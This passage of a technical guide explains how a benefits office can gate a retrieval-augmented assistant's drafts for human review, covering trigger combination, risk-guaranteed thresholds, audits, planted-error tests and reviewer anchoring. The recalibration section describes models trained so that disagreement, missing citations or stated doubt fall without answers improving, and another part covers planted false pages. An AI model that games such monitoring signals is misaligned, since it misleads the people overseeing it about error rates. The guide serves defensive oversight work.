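| Disagreement only | 23 | 62 | 27% |
| Retrieval only | 10 | 79 | 12% |
| Citation only | 3 | 37 | 7% |
| None | 24 | 708 | 3% |

The office can review drafts in the order of this table until it runs out of reviews. The rows with two or more alarms take 55 reviews and the disagreement-only row takes 85. The remaining 60 go to drafts from the retrieval-only row, which leaves about 30 errors missed. The error rate in the citation-only row is below the 8% threshold from the office's costs, so those drafts should go out without review even when reviewers have time to spare.

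The date check can run before the triggers in any of these rows. If it flags 1% of correct drafts, it uses 24 reviews and finds 15 errors. That leaves fewer reviews for the other triggers, which then catch about 3 fewer errors, so adding the date check catches about 12 more errors overall.

| Rule | Drafts deferred | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three triggers fires | 268 | 24 |
| At least two fire | 55 | 60 |
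| Disagreement or citation fires | 179 | 34 |
| Riskiest combinations first | 200 | 30 |
| Date check, then riskiest combinations | 200 | 17 |

### Learning the weights

An office doesn't know these rates in advance, so it has to estimate the risk of each combination from graded drafts. With many triggers, most combinations are too rare to count directly. Logistic regression, which Bacellar used to combine search statistics, gets around this by learning one weight per trigger. Fitting it to the table of combinations gives

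z = −3.53 + 1.73r + 2.45d + 2.07c,

where r, d and c are 1 if the retrieval, disagreement and citation triggers fire, and 0 otherwise. When only the disagreement trigger fires, z is −1.08, which corresponds to a risk of 25%, close to the true 27%.

When only the citation check fires, the regression estimates a 19% chance of error instead of 7%. It gives a missing citation the same weight in every case, but in this example a missing citation is strong evidence of an error if the search also did badly and weak evidence otherwise. The regression therefore ranks citation-only drafts above retrieval-only ones and misses about 32 errors with 200 reviews, compared with 30 in the correct order. Adding a term for two triggers firing together would fix this. The office can also replace the yes-or-no inputs with the triggers' actual scores, so that the regression can rank drafts within each row.

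Such interactions probably matter in real systems too. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026) found that a model's uncertainty tracks unsupported claims when the retrieved evidence constrains the answer. When the search covers the question poorly, the model can answer from memory and give unsupported claims a high probability. The weight on uncertainty should therefore depend on what the search found, which a plain sum can't express.

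Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built this dependence into a method called FRANQ. A small model estimates the probability f that the passages support a claim. The probability that the claim is true is then

f × P(true if supported) + (1 − f) × P(true if unsupported),

with a different uncertainty signal for each of the two conditional probabilities. If f is 0.9 and those probabilities are 0.95 and 0.30, the claim has an 88.5% chance of being true. The risk of 11.5% is above the office's threshold, so the gate defers the draft.

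Fadeeva and colleagues compared FRANQ with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and can learn interactions between signals. They scored each by how well its ranking removes wrong answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. On short answers, FRANQ beat an XGBoost model given all the available signals for three of four language models, for example by 0.540 to 0.503 for Llama 8B. But the best single signal scored 0.532 in that test, so most of FRANQ's lead came from XGBoost combining the signals badly.

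### How much labelled data a learned rule needs

To fit a rule, the office needs drafts that someone has graded as right or wrong, with every trigger's result recorded. The sample must include drafts on which no trigger fired, or the regression can't estimate how likely those are to be wrong.

Fairly few labels can be enough. FRANQ stopped improving after about 120 graded examples for short answers and about 300 for claims in long answers. It fits only simple curves that convert each signal into a probability. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* used far more data, fitting logistic regressions on 5,000 images.

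Rare errors require many more graded drafts. Suppose an outdated page causes errors in only 2 drafts in 1,000. A random sample of 200 graded drafts then has about a two-in-three chance of containing none of those errors. In such a sample, the date check would fire only on correct drafts, so the regression would give it a weight of zero or less. Even if one such error appeared, most fitting software would keep the check's weight small because it penalises large weights.

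Choosing triggers by their effect on AUROC leads to the same mistake. *EnsemHalDet* (2026) describes a common procedure that starts with no detectors and repeatedly adds the one that raises AUROC most, stopping when no detector raises it further or ten have been added. In the office's example, a trigger that catches 2 errors in 100 that all the others miss would raise AUROC by only about 0.01. With a few hundred labels, an increase that small can't be distinguished from noise.

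A weight of zero can also be specific to one dataset. Joren and colleagues found no use for the sufficiency label in a regression for a model that got only 18.4% of the MuSiQue questions right. On HotpotQA, an easier set, the label improved the same model's accuracy by more than 10% at the strictest cut-offs. The office should therefore keep a trigger for a rare but serious error out of the regression and let it defer a draft by itself.

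### What combined detectors have achieved

Published combinations have helped most when their signals came from different sources. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) combined agreement among samples, token probabilities and the verdict of a language model judge. On trivia questions answered by Llama-3-8B, the best judge alone had an AUROC of 0.888, and a weighted average of the three best detectors had 0.939. On questions about people and other entities answered by GPT-4o, the judge had 0.789 and the average had 0.857. On a set of adversarial questions answered by GPT-4o, the average did slightly worse than the judge, at 0.562 against 0.570.

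Nothing Chauhan tried worked on questions that have no answer. GPT-4o made up an answer to 90.6% of them, usually with high confidence and in every sample. Every combination scored between 0.41 and 0.61 across the three models, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash the average did worse than the judge alone. Chauhan recommends sending such questions elsewhere before any of these detectors runs. In a RAG system, a retrieval or sufficiency trigger can divert some of them.

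Chauhan also reports how much two detectors overlap. Llama-3-8B gave 205 wrong answers to 500 trivia questions. Sample agreement flagged 142 of them and token probability flagged 147, with 23 flagged only by agreement and 28 only by token probability. Neither detector flagged the other 35, about twice the 18 expected if their misses were independent. Adding token probability to agreement still cut the missed errors from 63 to 35, but it also raised the number of right answers flagged from 58 to 93, out of 295.

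Chauhan measures how well two detectors complement each other by the share of wrong answers that only one of them catches, here 51 of 205. The 35 errors that both missed matter more for a gate. A high share can mislead an office choosing triggers, because weak detectors also differ often. The study's highest share, 0.571, was for a pair on Gemini's trivia answers in which neither detector had an AUROC above 0.67. Pairwise counts aren't enough for three or more triggers, because they don't determine how often all of them fail together.

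Other ablations, which remove signals to see what each contributes, also favour combining them. Tong and colleagues removed influential words from a question and measured how the model's answer changed. This method scored 0.747 on GSM8K. Combining it with another kind of signal raised the score to 0.821, slightly above the best single detector's 0.806. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) combined several measures of consistency in a model's reasoning and answers, and removing any one generally made detection worse. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) started with a trivial signal, a word's position in the answer, and added groups of detectors one by one. The full combination did best, so some detectors added information beyond position.

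Combinations of similar detectors have done worse. *PARALLAX* (2026) combined four detectors that all read the same model's internal states. The combination scored 0.031 lower than the best single detector on TruthfulQA and 0.062 lower on RAGTruth. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), three ensembles of language models gave steadier results than single models, but none beat the best single model on any measure. The paper attributes this to correlated errors.

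Adding a bad signal can also make a trigger worse. *AB-RAG* (Kamthan, 2026) added up three signals with fixed weights: 0.70 for agreement among three samples, 0.25 for the spread of the search scores and 0.05 for the similarity between answer and passages. With Claude Haiku on trivia questions, the sum had an AUROC of 0.733, while agreement alone had 0.776. The gap was wider on multi-hop questions, where the sum had 0.682 and agreement alone had 0.769.

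Ties may explain part of this, because agreement among only three samples gives many answers the same score, and the other two signals then decide their order. The similarity signal by itself scored 0.374 and 0.353, worse than guessing. The system also searches again when its confidence is low, so the two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same answers. By testing each signal separately, Kamthan also found that the first version wrongly subtracted the spread of the search scores. Subtracting it gave an AUROC of 0.427, and adding it gave 0.573.

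### The order of the checks

Running cheap triggers first can save money. If the office defers a draft whenever any trigger fires, it can stop checking that draft after the first one does. In the running example, the retrieval trigger and the citation check together fire on 184 drafts, so the office would need to run the disagreement trigger on only the other 816. The order of the triggers doesn't change which drafts go to reviewers, but stopping early means the office can no longer rank drafts by the full combination of triggers that would fire on them.

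Releasing a draft early is risky because it skips checks that might have caught an error. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, designed a two-stage scheme that can release an answer after the first stage. It samples ten answers and measures how inconsistent they are. It accepts the answer if the inconsistency is below a lower threshold and marks it as wrong if the inconsistency is above an upper threshold. Only answers between the thresholds go to a second model for comparison.

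The scheme accepts every self-consistent error unless the lower threshold is so low that even identical answers go to the second model. Yet a second model is most useful for catching self-consistent errors.

The scheme still does well on average. Adding the strongest second model raised AUROC by up to 0.07 to 0.10, depending on which of three question sets was used. Xue and colleagues kept 95% of that gain when they called the second model on 72% to 86.5% of the questions, and 70% of it when they called the model on 39.5% to 48.5%. But AUROC doesn't show whether the lost gain came from self-consistent errors. They also found that a weaker second model worked best when the scheme called it on only some of the questions rather than all of them.

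A deferral gate can save its second-model calls for consistent drafts, which would otherwise go out unchecked. The second model has little to add on very inconsistent drafts because they will go to a person anyway. Consistent drafts are much more common, so checking them costs more than checking the inconsistent ones. An office that can't afford both resampling and a second model should probably start with the second model, which needs far fewer extra drafts.

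Confidence cascades have the same weakness, because any error the first model makes with high confidence never reaches the later models. Liu and colleagues had the most accurate decision model judge each item first, then passed the items it was least confident about to a weaker model, and then to a third. This beat the best single model by 1.9 to 3.3 points of balanced accuracy on three of five error types. Those gains are optimistic because they chose the best of 36 settings using the same items they scored.

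### A design procedure

The office can build its gate by starting from the causes of errors instead of from a list of available triggers.

1. **List the causes.** Grade a sample of drafts, note why each wrong one is wrong, and add causes that the pipeline makes possible even if the sample has none.
2. **Find what each cause silences.** For every trigger, ask whether the cause also affects the trigger's inputs or the model it runs on.
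3. **Assign a trigger that doesn't depend on the cause.** If none exists, the office needs a new source of information.
4. **Run every trigger on the same graded drafts.** Set aside the errors on which all of them are silent.
5. **Judge a new trigger by those remaining errors.** Count how many it catches, and how many right drafts it flags that no other trigger does.

The third step might give the following assignments.

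| Cause | Triggers it can silence | Trigger that doesn't depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| No page contains the rule, but one is on the same topic | Top retrieval score, resampling | Sufficiency rating from a different model |
| The model misreads a passage the same way each time | Retrieval score, resampling, missing citation | Answer from a second model |
| The wording misleads most models | All disagreement triggers | Table of the office's key figures |
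| The page is outdated | Nearly all triggers that read only the text | End dates in the document records |
| Someone planted a false page | Retrieval score, sufficiency rating, citation check | Record of who added and approved the page |

Fadeeva and colleagues tested something close to the last two causes by having GPT-4o put false facts into half of the retrieved passages. A score for whether the passages supported the answer became useless, at −0.028 on the scale where random ranking is 0. The probability the model assigned to the answer without seeing the passages scored 0.412, and FRANQ reached 0.478 when they changed it to use that probability for supported claims. The probability helped because it did not depend on the altered text, but it would help less with a rule that changed after the model was trained.

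For the fifth step, the office can reuse its cost rule and add a trigger if more than 8% of the drafts that only it flags are wrong. The date check flags 15 wrong drafts and about 7 right ones that no other trigger flags, so 68% are wrong. A second retrieval trigger would add about 1 wrong draft and, if its false alarms are independent of the others, 71 right ones, so less than 2% would be wrong.

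The citation check fails this test too, because only 7% of the drafts it alone flags are wrong. It is still worth using as an input to the ranking. With 200 reviews and no date check, ranking by retrieval and disagreement alone would miss about 33 errors, and adding the citation check reduces that to 30.

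## Setting thresholds and testing the gate in use

After the office ranks its drafts by risk, it has to choose a cut-off. A cut-off that looks good on graded drafts often does worse on new ones.

### Why a tuned threshold misses its target

Suppose the office wants at most 3% of its released answers to be wrong. The simple rule is to try every cut-off on the graded drafts and keep the loosest one with a released-error rate of 3% or less. If a cut-off with a true rate of 4% releases 200 of the graded drafts, 8 of those will be wrong on average, but in about 31% of samples 6 or fewer will be wrong and the cut-off will pass. Because the rule tries hundreds of cut-offs and keeps the loosest that passes, it tends to pick one whose error rate in this sample is lower than its true rate.

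Bacellar measured how often this happens with the retrieval confidence score. He pooled 1,000 MuSiQue questions and split them randomly into halves 2,000 times, choosing the cut-off on one half and checking it on the other. He counted an error when the search missed a needed passage. The simple rule exceeded its target in 56% to 67% of the splits, and by more than two points in 30% to 46%. In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, Lin and Dong (2026) report similar results for wrong answers, with the simple rule exceeding a 15% target in 61% to 72% of splits.

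### Selection with guaranteed risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, replace the observed error rate with an upper bound on the true one. If k of n released drafts in the graded sample are wrong, the exact binomial bound is the value of b that solves

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed from j = 0 to k.

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer errors if the true rate were b. With δ = 0.05, any true rate above b would produce k or fewer errors less than 5% of the time.

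If 5 of 200 released drafts are wrong, the observed rate is 2.5% but the bound is 5.2%, so an office with a target of 5% would have to reject this cut-off. With 4 wrong drafts, the bound is 4.5% and the cut-off passes. *COIN* (2025), which applies the same bound to language models, notes that standard statistics libraries can compute it.

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Grade a random sample of m drafts and sort them by score.
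2. Place the cut-off in the middle of the list, and count the released drafts and the errors among them.
3. Compute the bound, using δ divided by the number of cut-offs the search may try.
4. Try a looser cut-off if the bound meets the target and a stricter one if it doesn't, halving the remaining range each time.
5. Use the loosest cut-off that passed. If none passed, defer everything.

The division in step 3 corrects for the extra chances of passing by luck when the search tests several cut-offs. With 1,000 graded drafts, the search tests up to 10 cut-offs, so 95% confidence overall requires 99.5% confidence in each test. At that level, the upper bound on the error rate for 5 errors in 200 rises to 6.9%.

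COIN skips this correction on the grounds that the error rate typically rises as the cut-off loosens. But in Bacellar's tests, the measured error rate also rose at 19 of 100 steps towards a stricter cut-off on one dataset and at 51 of 100 on another. Still, the uncorrected bound exceeded the target in only 1% to 3% of Lin and Dong's splits, so skipping the correction may do little harm when the ranking is good.

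*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes another way to avoid the correction, which is to choose the cut-off on one labelled set and test it once on another. This suits the benefits office because its 200 daily reviews largely determine the cut-off. The office can set the cut-off at 80% coverage and use all its graded drafts for a single test. If the bound is too high, it needs more graded drafts, better triggers or more reviewers.

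### What the guarantee costs in coverage

Bacellar compared the simple rule with guaranteed-risk selection at 90% confidence. Coverage is averaged over all splits, including those where no cut-off passed, which count as zero.

| Target | Simple rule: splits over target | Simple rule: coverage | Guaranteed: splits over target | Guaranteed: coverage | Guaranteed: no cut-off passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
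| 30% | 56.1% | 79.5% | 6.3% | 64.1% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 60.7% | 67.5% | 7.3% | 42.2% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 64.0% | 51.4% | 6.5% | 9.0% | 60.0% |
| 15% | 67.3% | 35.4% | 3.9% | 0.8% | 93.3% |

The guarantee held, but at a target of 20% the system usually had to defer every question, largely because the cut-off was chosen on only about 500 questions. Geifman and El-Yaniv had about 5,000 images and a classifier that was right on 93.5% of them. They could guarantee an error rate of 1% with 99.9% confidence while classifying 78% of the images. For the office, an observed error rate of 2.5% gives an upper bound of 5.2% if the graded sample has 200 released drafts, and about 3.5% if it has 1,000.

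Bacellar also tried a less cautious method, which tests a fixed list of cut-offs from strict to loose. It kept 49% to 71% coverage at the two looser targets, but exceeded those targets in 13% to 21% of splits. Some of those overshoots were probably sampling noise, since each check used only about 250 answered questions.

In Lin and Dong's tests, the exact bound reduced coverage from 56–67% to 35–55%, depending on the model and dataset. Their figures need some caution because two almost identical selection rules exceeded the target in 18–27% of splits in one comparison and 65–72% in another.

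### Conformal risk control

A related method limits the average loss instead of the chance of missing the target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, require a loss that never rises as the cut-off gets stricter. The office can count a loss of 1 for every draft that is both wrong and released, and 0 otherwise. With n graded drafts and a target α, the method picks the loosest cut-off for which

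(wrong drafts released + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 graded drafts and a target of 3%, the cut-off may release up to 29 wrong ones. The calculation adds 1 to that count in case the next draft is also wrong, which makes 30 out of 1,000, or 3%.

The result limits the share of all drafts that are wrong and released. If 80% of drafts are released, 3% of all drafts is 3.75% of released answers. The limit holds only on average over possible graded samples. In a question-answering test with a target of 0.30, Angelopoulos and colleagues measured an average loss of 0.2996 over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 0.015, so many splits must have exceeded the target. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) explains that a measured rate above the target therefore doesn't contradict the guarantee. Guaranteed-risk selection is the better choice for an office that wants assurance about the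 one cut-off it will use.

The same formula doesn't work for the released-error rate, because that rate can rise when the gate defers a correct answer. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can then fail badly. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, offers a replacement with a margin that depends on how far the cut-off moves when one graded case is removed. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, point out that this margin grows when coverage is low, because it must be divided by the share of answers released. A margin of half a point becomes 5 points at 10% coverage.

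Both methods assume that future cases resemble the graded ones. Guaranteed-risk selection requires independent draws from the same source, while conformal risk control requires only exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the graded and future cases does not depend on their order.

The office can correct for one kind of change, a shift in the mix of questions. If pension questions rise from 10% to 30% of the total, it can multiply the weight of each graded pension draft by 3 and the weight of every other graded draft by 0.78. This works only if pension drafts are as likely to be wrong as before.

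### When a stricter threshold makes things worse

The office can easily use graded drafts to check the condition that Doku proved, which is that no band just below a cut-off may be more accurate than the cases above it. Suppose the office releases 800 drafts, 30 of them wrong, and sorts them into four equal bands by risk score.

| Band of 200 released drafts | Wrong drafts | Released-error rate after deferring this band and those above it |
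|---|---|---|
| Most suspect | 10 | 3.3% |
| Second | 4 | 4.0% |
| Third | 4 | 6.0% |
| Least suspect | 12 | No answers released |

The rate starts at 3.75%. Deferring the first band lowers it, but deferring the second raises it because those drafts are better than the ones that remain. This could happen if the least suspect band contained many answers from outdated pages. Because the bands are so small, the office should confirm the pattern on a second sample before acting on it.

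A lower released-error rate isn't always worth its cost either. At the office's prices, releasing the first band costs 1,000 for its 10 errors. Deferring it costs 1,000 for the reviews plus 600 for the 6 answers that would still be wrong. The band's error rate is 5%, below the 8% at which review pays for itself.

Doku found the first problem in film ratings split by date. Dropping the 10% of predictions with the least data behind them reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 stars, but dropping 25% increased it to 1.035. On advertising data, a score with hand-set weights also put its groups in the wrong order. Fitting the weights by logistic regression corrected the order, so an office that finds such a pattern should first check how it combines its triggers.

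### Auditing released answers

Reviewers normally see only the drafts that the gate defers. If they find fewer errors this month, the model may have improved, or the triggers may have stopped catching its errors. Complaints are a poor substitute for data on released answers, because a claimant who is wrongly told that her deadline has passed may not appeal.

The office therefore needs to review a random sample of the answers that the gate would release. The reviewer should look up the current rule independently, because someone who reads only the cited page will approve an answer even when that page is outdated.

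If an audit of 300 answers finds no errors, the 95% upper bound b on the error rate is 1.0%, found by solving (1 − b)³⁰⁰ = 0.05. For any error-free sample of n answers, the bound is about 3/n, so bounding the rate at 0.2% requires about 1,500 answers without an error.

The same sample can estimate the all-silent rate if the gate defers every draft on which any trigger fires. Suppose the office releases 800 drafts a day, and an audit of 300 of them finds 11 wrong, or 3.7%. At that rate, the office releases about 29 wrong answers a day. If reviewers find another 70 among the deferred drafts each day, the all-silent rate is 29/(29 + 70), or about 30%.

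This estimate is rough because the audit is compatible with a released-error rate from about 2% to 6%, so the all-silent rate could be between 19% and 41%. It could be lower still if reviewers miss errors in the deferred drafts. If the gate ranks drafts and releases some on which a trigger fired, the office should count only the audited errors on which no trigger fired.

Audits use up reviews. At 15 a day, the office would take 20 days to check 300 answers. In the example with three triggers, about 11% of the drafts reviewed last are wrong, so using 15 of those reviews for audits means catching 1.7 fewer errors a day. The audited drafts contain about half an error a day, which the office can correct if it audits before release. The net effect is roughly one more wrong answer a day. That seems acceptable, since without audits the office would have no direct measure of how often its released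 answers are wrong. Audits also provide the graded examples of drafts that set off no trigger, which a learned rule needs.

### Planted tests

Random audits are slow to find rare errors, so the office should also create errors on purpose in a test copy of the system, where no claimant can receive the answers.

| What the office plants | What should catch it | What the test can't show |
|---|---|---|
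| A question whose answer it has removed from the collection | Sufficiency rating, retrieval score or a refusal | Much, if it also removed related pages that could mislead the model |
| A passage with one number or name changed | A second source or a table of key figures | Whether a real false page would look as ordinary |
| An old page without its replacement | The check on end dates | Whether staff record end dates reliably |
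| A draft with its citation removed | The citation check | Whether uncited drafts are often wrong |
| A draft that gives the wrong figure from the right passage | A second model or a table of key figures | How well resampling works, since it writes new drafts |

Each test should record every trigger's result, as well as whether the gate deferred the draft. Otherwise, a trigger could stop working unnoticed because another catches the same errors. The number of tests also matters, because even if the gate catches all 30 planted errors of one type, its miss rate for similar errors could be as high as 9.5%. Tests with planted errors measure miss rates but not how common each type of error is, so the office also needs random audits.

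Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) show in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* that testing a product on questions its documents don't answer can reveal a lot. They work for CustomGPT.ai, one of the three vendors whose products they tested. They loaded each product with one web document per question, then asked it 1,000 factual questions three times. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer.

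| Product | Questions declined | Right when it answered | Missing-answer trials answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% |
| Google Gemini | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but Gemini answered in 53 of the 54 trials where the collection did not contain the answer. The other two products differed by only 3 trials, which is too few to mean anything.

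The vendor tie is a reason for caution, but several features of the study limit its influence. Three models from different companies graded the answers without being told which product produced them, Do Rosario and colleagues released their logs, and OpenAI's product ranked first on their main score. OpenAI's and Google's products had an explicit instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer, but CustomGPT.ai's did not.

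A high abstention rate is not good in itself. CustomGPT.ai's product declined 45 trials with missing answers, but it also declined 289 whose answers were in the collection, mostly because its search returned nothing to cite. Answers given without evidence can also be correct, as 33 of Gemini's 53 were. These were public facts that could have been in the model's training data, which is less likely to include an office's internal rules.

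The study also suggests that a missing-citation trigger can miss many wrong answers. Apart from the trials with missing answers, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources, and all of Gemini's had retrieved text attached. OpenAI's product did not provide comparable data.

### When to recalibrate

A threshold applies only to the system on which the office set it. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) recommends recalibrating after a change in the task, the mix of prompts, the answering model, the risk score, the verifier or the grading rules. In a RAG system, the threshold also needs recalibrating after a change of retriever or a large change to the collection, because either can shift every retrieval score.

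The damage can be large and hard to predict. In that paper, a cut-off set for 5% risk on arithmetic problems gave a 14.8% risk on GSM8K maths problems, while one set on GSM8K gave 5.1% on arithmetic. In a test of RAG systems, *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found that calibrating on claims written by a different model could let factual accuracy fall below its target. According to *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, the average risk can in theory rise by as much as the statistical distance between old and new cases. If a fifth of the questions are of a new kind, the risk could reach 23% in the worst case, against a target of 3%.

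Another reason to recalibrate is that a vendor may train its model in ways that directly reward the signals the triggers measure. If the model is trained to give the same answer every time, disagreement will fall whether or not the answers improve. Rewarding citations could likewise reduce missing citations, and rewarding confident wording could reduce stated doubt. Vendors don't always announce such changes, so the office should track how often each trigger fires. If the disagreement trigger drops from 10% of drafts to 4% after an update, the office can rerun its planted tests that day and then audit more drafts until it has enough new graded ones to recalibrate.

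Small changes may not justify recalibrating the threshold. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studied models' calls to software tools, found that violations grew with the size of the shift when the threshold was left unchanged, but stayed near 0.3% with regular recalibration. It suggests measuring the shift and recalibrating when it nears the size at which the old threshold would exceed its limit.

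Recalibration can also fail. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared fixed thresholds with adaptive ones, which adjust as new graded results arrive. When the data drifted over time, fixed thresholds exceeded their target error rate in 15 of 25 set-ups and adaptive ones in only 1. On an entirely new dataset, both failed in 14 of 16 runs. The base error rates there were 40% to 84% and the target was 10%, so the few runs that met the target did so by declining almost everything.

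Doku got a worse result on the film ratings, where predictions were slightly less accurate with thresholds reset on recent data than with the original ones. The drift had made the ranking itself unreliable, because a film or user with many old ratings still looked safe after tastes had changed. Switching to a different signal helped, whether that was disagreement among five separately trained models or the time since the last rating. Adding the old rating counts back to the time-based signal made it worse. Similarly, an office whose rules change often will probably gain more from recording when each rule last changed than from repeatedly adjusting the cut-off for how well a page matches the question.

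## What reviewers do with deferred cases

A deferred draft goes to a person, who approves it, corrects it or writes a new answer. The office's cost rule assumed that 3% of answers are still wrong after review. The true share will be higher if reviewers repeat the model's errors, which can happen when they read the draft first and find it convincing, or when they look up the relevant rule in the same outdated collection. Like a trigger, a review can then miss an error for the same reason the model made it.

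In the earlier example, the gate deferred 200 drafts, 70 of them wrong, and 6 answers were still wrong after review. If reviewers approve one wrong draft in five, that number rises to 14.

### Reading the draft first

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 125 caseworkers, whose work is similar to that of reviewers. The researchers recruited them from Los Angeles non-profits and gave each one 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong.

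Suggestions raised overall accuracy from 49% to 70%, because most of them were right. The table shows accuracy on the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

A gate sends reviewers the drafts most likely to be wrong, so the average benefit of suggestions is a poor predictor of how much these drafts will help. If 35% of deferred drafts are wrong, as in the example above, these figures imply that showing the draft would lower accuracy from 75% to 66% on easy questions and raise it from 22% to 49% on hard ones. Seeing the draft may therefore hurt reviewers who know the rules well and help those who don't. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the estimate for those is rough.

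The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between a chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. But Gosciak and colleagues had asked them not to use outside tools, and reviewers who can open the guidance should catch more wrong drafts.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The initial run of correct suggestions probably built trust, whereas someone reviewing a deferred case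 knows that the draft triggered a deferral.

Time pressure makes anchoring worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave an AI's estimate about half the weight in their final estimates, and they relied on it more when short of time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people also defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports more reassuring evidence from a trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, so the doctors it helped probably did not copy its assessments wholesale. The comparison did not test whether they repeated the chatbot's errors.

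### Asking for the reviewer's own answer first

The office could have reviewers write their own answer before they see the draft. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's with doctors who saw the AI's first. The 70 US doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the AI, doctors scored 75%.

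Doctors took an average of 688 seconds per case when they gave their own answer first and 631 seconds when they did not. This 57-second difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions.

If the office's reviews also took 9% to 15% longer, reviewers would finish between 175 and 183 a day instead of 200. The office would stop reviewing the least risky drafts, about 11% of which are wrong, so it would catch 2 or 3 fewer errors. The change would still reduce errors overall if it stopped reviewers from approving more than 3 of the 70 wrong drafts.

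The trial doesn't show whether it would. The AI scored 87% by itself, so following it rarely did much harm. A gate, however, sends people the cases where following the model is most dangerous. Judging by the results on wrong suggestions, a gain of more than 3 drafts seems likely, at least for reviewers who know the rules.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on the doctors' answers, even though its prompt told it to analyse each case independently. When it received the doctor's answer along with the case, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. If the office's reviewers use a second model to check their answers, that model should therefore answer before it receives theirs.

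### Hiding the draft or showing only the evidence

Withholding the AI's draft keeps reviewers from anchoring on it, but can cause a different error. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who had to treat patients whose breathing failure could have any combination of three causes. An AI scored each cause separately. When it was wrong about one, some clinicians saw the wrong score and others saw the message "the model defers to you" instead.

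| | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong score shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Score withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the score prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a missing score as a sign that the cause was absent, or may have paid more attention to the causes the model did score. The effect was much smaller among clinicians who had used such tools before, although they also differed from the others in age and profession.

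The same could happen with an answer in several parts. If the office shows a reviewer two paragraphs that passed the gate and leaves out a third, the reviewer may send the claimant only those two. The office should tell the reviewer which part is missing and ask for it.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at Google DeepMind of a gate much like the office's. An AI fact-checked each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers 50 times. When at most 62% of its verdicts on a sentence agreed, people judged the sentence instead. On the 280 sentences deferred this way, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and an unaided person was right 69.3% of the time.

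The researchers then showed different groups different parts of the AI's work. Search results with quotations from the sources raised accuracy to 73.3%, and no other form of help produced a significant gain. The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and did not lower it on sentences the AI had misjudged. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to between 84% and 86% where the AI was right, but they did worse than unaided people where it was wrong.

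The benefit of the quotations faded with practice. In a later round with the same pool of people, they no longer made a significant difference, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. The office should start by showing quotations without a verdict, then check every few months whether they still help.

### Where the reviewer looks up the rule

A reviewer who never sees the draft can still repeat its error by searching the same collection. For example, the date check might defer a draft because the page it relies on is out of date. If the reviewer then looks up "appeal deadline" in the assistant's own search tool, the old page may come up first again.

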